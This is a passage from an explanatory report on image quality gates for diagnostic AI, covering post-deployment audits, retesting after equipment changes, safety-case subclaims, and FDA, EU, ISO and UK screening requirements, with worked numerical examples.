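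Readers can also miss images that look good but lie outside the acceptance range, like the sharp-kernel CT scans. The audit should therefore include a reference diagnosis for some patients, including some whom the classifier cleared.

Random selection matters because patients who return for an examination aren't typical. In the Bay Area study, IDx-DR had a specificity of 60.3% among 80 visits followed by an in-person examination. If that specificity applied to everyone, the system would have flagged nearly 40% of healthy patients, yet it flagged only 19.0% of all the visits it accepted. Most of the patients examined in person came because of a positive or ungradable result, so false alarms were heavily overrepresented.

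The share of accepted patients whom the classifier flags is still worth plotting. In the Bay Area programme, it rose from 5.6% under human readers to 19.0% in the AI phase, starting in the first month. Dow and colleagues suggest that dark images and other flaws from undilated pupils may have caused some of the AI's errors. If so, the gate was accepting images that the classifier couldn't handle well. The system may also have found disease that the human readers missed, since their sensitivity was 69.5% against in-person examination. The flag rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but an audit with a reference diagnosis can.

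### When to test again

Even if every chart looks normal, the gate needs a new test after changes such as a new camera or scanner, new firmware, new reconstruction or image-processing software, a changed scanning protocol, or a new version of the gate or classifier. The mammography upgrade described earlier seemed routine but roughly tripled an AI's recall rate.

When the gate changes, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare their decisions image by image. Comparing only the rejection rates can miss many changed decisions. Suppose each version rejects 40 of 1,000 images, but only 25 images are rejected by both. The rate is 4% both times, but the decision has changed for 30 images, and a reader should look at all 30.

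A new classifier version needs more checks, because the old gate's limits may be wrong for it. Once the developer has repeated the stress test and adjusted the gate if necessary, the hospital should run the new classifier and the gate silently on recent images.

Stored images are of little use for checking the gate after a change of camera or firmware, because they came from the old equipment. The hospital can instead photograph the same patients with the old and new cameras or, for new CT reconstruction software, reconstruct saved raw data with both the old and new versions. The American College of Radiology gives medical physicists a role in assessing how hardware or protocol changes affect AI, so the hospital should tell them about a planned upgrade before it happens.

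A gate that runs on the vendor's server can change without any action by the hospital. Under the practice parameter, manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version, and hospitals should keep an inventory of the versions they use. The hospital could also submit the same 20 stored images every morning, including several that score close to the threshold. If an unchanged gate always gives identical files the same scores, any difference means that something has changed.

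The hospital also needs to decide in advance who can switch the system off and what results would require it. For example, after a failed audit, it could send the affected camera's photographs to human readers instead of the classifier until a retest succeeds. If the rejection rate rises, loosening the gate to bring it back to normal would be dangerous, because the extra rejections may be correct.

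### The Assess-AI registry

Hospitals can also compare their results with those of other sites. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, collects AI results, de-identified radiology reports, anonymised patient characteristics and examination metadata. Commercial language models extract the findings from the reports, according to the college, and the registry measures how often the AI's results agree with those findings. Hospitals can see how agreement changes over time, compare it with national figures, and investigate disagreements on their own premises.

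The registry supports 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs and assessing breast density (American College of Radiology, 2026). Detecting diabetic retinopathy isn't among them, so an eye-screening programme has to do its own monitoring.

Agreement with the radiologist's report is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report, and the language model may misread the report. The measure is also of little use for checking a gate's rejections, because a rejected examination has no AI result to compare with the report.

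A fall in agreement doesn't reveal its cause either, but examination metadata could help narrow it down. If agreement falls on one scanner in the week after its software upgrade and stays the same on five others with similar patients, the upgrade is the most likely cause, and the metadata could show that pattern. It can't show a change that the header doesn't record, such as a processing setting that someone altered during maintenance. Soliman, whose CT experiments appeared earlier, argues that output and metadata monitoring can't tell whether the scans or the patients have changed. The scanner example suggests that this is too strong as a general claim, and the preprint didn't test the registry or any other monitoring programme.

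Fornell writes in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the registry collects "DICOM image data", but the college's own announcements mention only metadata, so it is unclear how much image information the registry holds. A hospital can itself record a few pixel measurements, such as noise and sharpness, for every examination it sends to the classifier. If agreement falls and those measurements shift on the same day, the hospital should examine the scanner first. If agreement falls but the measurements stay the same, a change in the patients, the classifier or the way radiologists write their reports becomes more likely.

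## Judging the evidence: the safety argument and what regulators ask for

Before a hospital starts using a gate, an assessor has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. The assessor may work for a regulator, a hospital or a screening programme, and usually receives a long file of test results and plans. A safety argument, also called a safety case, organises this material. It states one top claim, breaks it into subclaims that must all be true, and attaches evidence to each.

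The top-level claim in a gate's safety argument combines the two conditions from the first section: the classifier performs as promised on accepted images, and patients whose images are rejected are no worse off than they would be without the gate.

### Six subclaims and what would defeat them

The table gives the subclaims, with the evidence for each and a finding that would defeat it.

| Subclaim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that only seems to | Finding that would defeat it |
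|---|---|---|---|
| The acceptance range is right | Stress tests of the classifier on real images near each limit | Experts' opinion that the images look good | Many missed cases in a group of images inside the range |
| The gate detects images outside the range | Error rates at the final threshold, for each device and defect | A high AUC, or high agreement on mostly good images | The gate accepts most images with a defect that makes the classifier fail |
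| The system obeys the gate | Tests of the whole system with the gate stopped, delayed or returning nonsense | A diagram in which the classifier comes after the gate | One disease result for an image that the gate never accepted |
| The classifier performs as promised on accepted images | Sensitivity and specificity in consecutive patients at clinics like the buyer's | Accuracy on images that researchers picked for their quality | Much lower sensitivity on one of the listed cameras |
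| Rejected patients get the care they need | Attendance and diagnoses for everyone the gate rejected | A label that tells clinics to refer them | The fallback finds fewer cases than the classifier would have found |
| All of this stays true | Audits of accepted images, and new tests after upgrades | A steady rejection rate | A software upgrade since the last test |

A finding can defeat a subclaim by showing that it is false, as when the gate in Punjab accepted 46 of 50 ungradable eyes. It can also show that the evidence for the subclaim is worthless, for example because the same patients supplied images for training and testing. The upgrade in the last row also defeats a subclaim in this second way. The gate may still work in these cases, so the assessor should ask for a new test before rejecting the gate.

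Strong evidence for one subclaim can't make up for weak evidence for another. If an assessor considers each of the six subclaims 95% likely to be true, and the subclaims are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how likely the subclaims are to be false together.

A developer can supply most of the evidence for the first four subclaims. The last two depend largely on the hospital, because its staff arrange the fallback and maintain the cameras. An assessor who reads only the developer's file therefore can't establish that the top claim holds for any particular hospital.

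The safety argument also shows which test results a later change invalidates. If a hospital loosens the gate's threshold, the stress test results remain valid, but the gate's error rates, the accuracy on accepted images and the results for rejected patients no longer apply, because they were measured at the old threshold. Retraining the classifier invalidates the stress test results as well.

### An invented submission with a high AUC

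Suppose a developer submits a retinal classifier with a gate. In the bench test, the gate had an AUC of 0.97 against human graders. In the clinical study, 2,000 of the 2,400 adults got a result from the classifier. It flagged 186 of the 200 who had the disease (93%) and cleared 1,638 of the 1,800 who didn't (91%). The researchers excluded the other 400 people for poor image quality, and the file contains no other information about them.

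An AUC of 0.97 means that the gate scores a randomly chosen gradable photograph better than a randomly chosen ungradable one 97% of the time. But a clinic uses the gate at a single threshold, and the AUC doesn't give the error rates there. If the scores of both kinds of photograph follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUC of 0.97 could operate at any of these three thresholds.

| Gradable photographs rejected | Ungradable photographs accepted |
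|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 3% |

The graders' labels also don't show which photographs the classifier can handle, so the AUC is weak support even for the second subclaim and no support for the fifth.

The 400 excluded people are a sixth of all participants, enough to change the result. The next table assumes that the programme needs a whole-pathway sensitivity of 85%.

| Diseased people among the 400 | Sensitivity if the fallback finds none of them | Sensitivity if it finds half | Share it must find to reach 85% |
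|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84.5% | 89.1% | 5% |
| 40 | 77.5% | 85.8% | 45% |
| 80 | 66.4% | 80.7% | 65% |

If 40 of the 400 have the disease, referring all 400 would add 360 unnecessary referrals, raising the total from 162 to 522.

The assessor should request the following:

1. The number of correct and wrong acceptances and rejections at the threshold that clinics will use, for each camera.
2. A record for each of the 2,400 people, with the number of attempts, the gate's decision, the classifier's result and the reference diagnosis.
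3. The classifier's results on the stored photographs of the 400. This needs no new patients.
4. Diagnoses for the 400. If nobody has examined them, the developer should arrange prompt eye examinations for a random sample, since new disease may develop in the meantime.
5. The stress tests behind the acceptance range, and the results of tests in which the gate crashed or didn't answer.
6. A plan from each clinic for its rejected patients, with attendance figures from similar patients.

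A sample of 150 would give a rough estimate of how many of the 400 have the disease. If 15 of the 150 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 16%, or 25 to 63 of the 400. The sample would be too small to measure the classifier's sensitivity on rejected photographs. If the classifier flagged 9 of the 15, the interval for sensitivity would run from 32% to 84%.

Until the answers arrive, the file supports the narrower claim that, among people who get a result, the classifier flags about 93% of those with the disease (confidence interval 89% to 96%). The assessor could reasonably allow a trial at a clinic where a specialist examines every rejected patient on the same day. If those examinations find every case, sensitivity across the whole pathway will be at least as high as sensitivity on accepted images. The clinic would need enough specialists to examine one patient in six.

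### The FDA's controls for retinal software

A regulator's authorisation doesn't prove that anyone has produced this kind of evidence. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US health-policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, cites a study of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. Clinical performance studies were reported in public records for about half of the devices, and the records for a quarter included an explicit statement that there had been none.

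Retinal diagnostic software has to meet more specific rules. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a new device category, 21 CFR 886.1100, with "special controls" that later products in the category must also meet. The table covers the controls relevant to an image quality gate, based on the text that Innolitics reproduces.

| Requirement | Bearing on a gate |
|---|---|
| Describe how the camera's characteristics should affect performance, and set minimum specifications | Direct for the hardware part of the acceptance range |
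| Plan for the failure of any component that could lead to wrong patient reports | Inferred: test what happens when the gate fails |
| Measure performance across all the results the device can give | Inferred: include patients whose result is "insufficient quality" |
| Measure how results vary with the operator and the camera | Inferred: count changes in the gate's decision too |
| Train operators to take good images, and test the effect of the training | Direct for image quality, but concerns people rather than the gate |
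| Define which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness | Inferred: include changes to the gate and its threshold |
| Explain in the labelling how to get good images and what spoils them | Direct for image quality |

None of the controls requires a gate. The FDA's decision lists "operator failure to provide images that meet input quality specifications" as a risk, but its remedies are labelling, training and usability testing. IDx-DR nevertheless has a gate, and IDx had to describe its image-quality algorithm to the FDA.

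The other two risks on the list are false positives and false negatives. Neither covers a patient whose images the gate rejects and who never reaches an eye clinic. Under the label, clinics should retest or refer patients whose images are rejected, but the controls don't explicitly require anyone to check whether those patients attend, so an assessor has to ask for this separately.

The usability test is also weaker evidence than it seems. IDx aimed to show that newly trained operators could take four adequate photographs of at least 80% of people, and it reported 96%. IDx used IDx-DR's own gate to determine which photographs were adequate, so a gate that accepted everything would have produced 100%. IDx would have needed independent graders to show that the photographs were good. The result does show that operators could usually get the system to give an answer.

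### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's general advice for AI devices is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in early October 2026 and is marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA's website. An earlier FDA agenda gave the final version lower priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months. Even a final version would contain recommendations that a developer could meet in another way, unlike the special controls, which are binding.

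The draft refers to gates more directly than the special controls do. It recommends that developers describe the model's inputs, "including quality control criteria or algorithms", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A developer who follows this advice would disclose the rules or model used to decide which images to accept.

Other parts apply to a gate by inference. Developers should list the compatible input devices and acquisition protocols, and this list partly defines which images a gate should accept. If users can change settings such as alert thresholds, the developer should explain who may change them and how users can tell which setting is active. This would matter for a gate whose strictness each hospital can adjust. The FDA also warns that a change in the systems that supply the images can affect performance without users noticing.

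FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reports that the draft recommends separate test results for each type of acquisition equipment, each clinical site and, where relevant, users of different skill levels. The draft also recommends repeated measurements where feasible. The assessor should ask for rejection rates in the same groups, since differences between groups can be missed when only accuracy is reported.

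The FDA issued the final version of a separate guidance document on later changes to a device in August 2025, according to the National Law Review. A developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications, and can make them without a new submission once the FDA has authorised the plan. Such a plan could presumably cover a new threshold for an additional camera. It would need to state the tests that the threshold must pass, including its effect on rejected patients.

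### ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, applies to gates only by inference. Under the standard, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk and checks that each measure works. To reduce risk, the manufacturer looks first to safer design, then to protective measures in the device, and then to information for users.

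For blurred photographs, training the classifier to cope with blur would be safer design, a gate would be a protective measure, and a warning against submitting them would be information. A developer who relies on the warning alone should have to explain why neither of the stronger measures was practicable.

The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a measure creates new risks, and a gate always does. A developer might record "missed disease because of a blurred image" in its risk file, with the gate as the measure that addresses it. The file also needs an entry such as "delayed diagnosis because the gate rejected the image and the patient didn't attend the referral". The special controls don't list that risk, but a thorough ISO 14971 analysis should find it.

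The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. An image quality gate that withholds a result for an unsuitable image is a natural way to meet the resilience requirement, though the Act doesn't specifically require one. The instructions should also say whether the accuracy figure covers only accepted images.

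Under the EU AI Act, AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

### What the UK's screening committee looks for

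The UK National Screening Committee advises on whether a whole programme should change, a broader question than whether a product is safe to sell. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, set out how the committee weighs evidence. They argue that evidence on test accuracy should lead to a judgement about the whole screening pathway, including hospital referrals, costs and patients' health.

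Three types of study could build on one another. The first runs the software on a large set of past images from consecutive patients. The second runs it silently in a working clinic, which can reveal technical problems that don't occur on a research server. Only the third directly measures the effect on patients. It lets the results affect care and compares the programme with and without the software, ideally in a randomised trial.

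The first two types can show how many images a gate rejects, but not whether patients whose images are rejected attend the fallback. A developer who has completed only those two therefore lacks direct evidence for the fifth subclaim.

Macdonald and colleagues also prefer studies in which independent researchers choose the images, run the software and analyse the results. They suggest that developers' results may differ from those of independent researchers partly because developers' test sets leave out poor or ungradable images. Test sets with added difficult cases, such as patients with cataracts, are useful for testing particular problems but can't replace sets of consecutive patients. The test images should match UK practice in camera hardware, protocols, processing and file formats.

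In a 2021 review for the committee, Zhelev and colleagues found that only three of ten systems had been evaluated in good-quality UK studies. One of the three was EyeArt version 2.1. By the argument above, its results wouldn't automatically apply to a later version with a different gate or classifier.

The committee considers gates mainly in terms of their place in the pathway. In one proposed use, software replaces the first human grader, and people still check the photographs that it flags or can't grade. A rejection therefore takes up graders' time but doesn't send the patient straight to hospital. The greater danger is that the software accepts an ungradable photograph and clears the patient. A human would check 10% of the patients it clears, the same share as is checked when human graders clear patients today. One system in the English comparison gave a negative result for nearly 3,600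 visits with ungradable photographs, and a random 10% check would have covered only about 360 of them.

Macdonald and colleagues suggest raising the 10% for AI, at least temporarily. A targeted check would be more efficient. For example, a human could review the photographs of every cleared patient whose gate score barely passed, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample would still be needed because it could catch bad photographs that the gate had scored as good.

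They also want studies to report which grades of disease the software confuses, because missing sight-threatening retinopathy is much worse than missing the earliest signs. A table of these errors could include a column for patients without a result, so readers could see how many of those with severe disease the gate had rejected.

### Paragon's proposal to compare each patient with the training data

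Paragon Health Institute proposes a voluntary check called Digital Similarity Analysis, which would compare each patient's image with the images the developer used to train and test the device. It would warn the doctor about an unusual image before the device analyses it. The doctor could then avoid using the device, seek a second check of its result, or use it and trust the result less.

The proposal extends an idea from Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu, who argue for using an algorithm only in groups for which it works well. For example, they would not use a breast cancer algorithm on men if it had been trained only on women. Paragon objects that a patient's group is a poor guide to whether the device will work for that patient. Someone from a well-represented group can have an unusual image, and someone from a poorly represented group can have an image that the device handles well.

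The similarity score would combine four measures:

- how similar the patient's image is to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole
- how similar it is to the single closest test image.

The test images would get more weight because the developer used them to check the device's performance. Hospitals would upload images to a secure service run by the manufacturer or another company, so the training data would stay confidential.

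The proposal could add a check to existing devices that lack one, and the check would respond to differences between machines and operators as well as between patients. It would also examine every new image, whereas certification applies to a device at one point in time. Paragon argues that standard software shared by many hospitals would cost less than hiring consultants to certify each device, which matters for rural hospitals.

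The main weakness is that similarity to past images doesn't show that the device will be right. Paragon acknowledges that an unusual image doesn't predict failure, and that researchers would have to establish the thresholds by experiment. Assuming that the device will be right about a familiar image is more dangerous. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test photographs were blurred and the classifier got 20 of those 50 wrong. A new blurred photograph could get a high similarity score because it closely resembles several of the 50, even though the classifier was wrong on 40% of them. A better version would look up the classifier's results on the most similar test images and warn the doctor if many were wrong.

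Another difficulty is that the check would use general image features instead of the device's own, to protect trade secrets. In the comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, most detectors could barely tell one pathology scanner from another even when they used the classifier's own features. Some of the suggested tools are also better suited to other tasks. The structural similarity index, for example, was designed to compare a damaged image with its original, and two healthy patients' scans may get a low similarity score because their anatomy differs.

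The third option open to the doctor is also risky, because someone who sees "no disease detected" next to a warning cannot tell how much less to trust the result. A gate avoids this problem by withholding the result. Uploading each image to another service could also slow down a clinic with a poor internet connection, as happened in Thailand.

Paragon claims that the check wouldn't need FDA approval, because it judges whether a device is suitable and doesn't perform the medical task. That is doubtful, since the check could determine whether a patient gets a diagnosis from the device. IDx-DR's quality check was part of the product that the FDA reviewed. The agency might treat a separate product differently, but Paragon cites no ruling that says so.

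Paragon gives no test results for the check and suggests a pilot in the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs 1,380 facilities. The pilot would be informative only if the AI device also analysed the flagged images, as in the design described earlier for gates. If the device's error rate were about the same on flagged and unflagged images, the warnings would only waste patients' and doctors' time.
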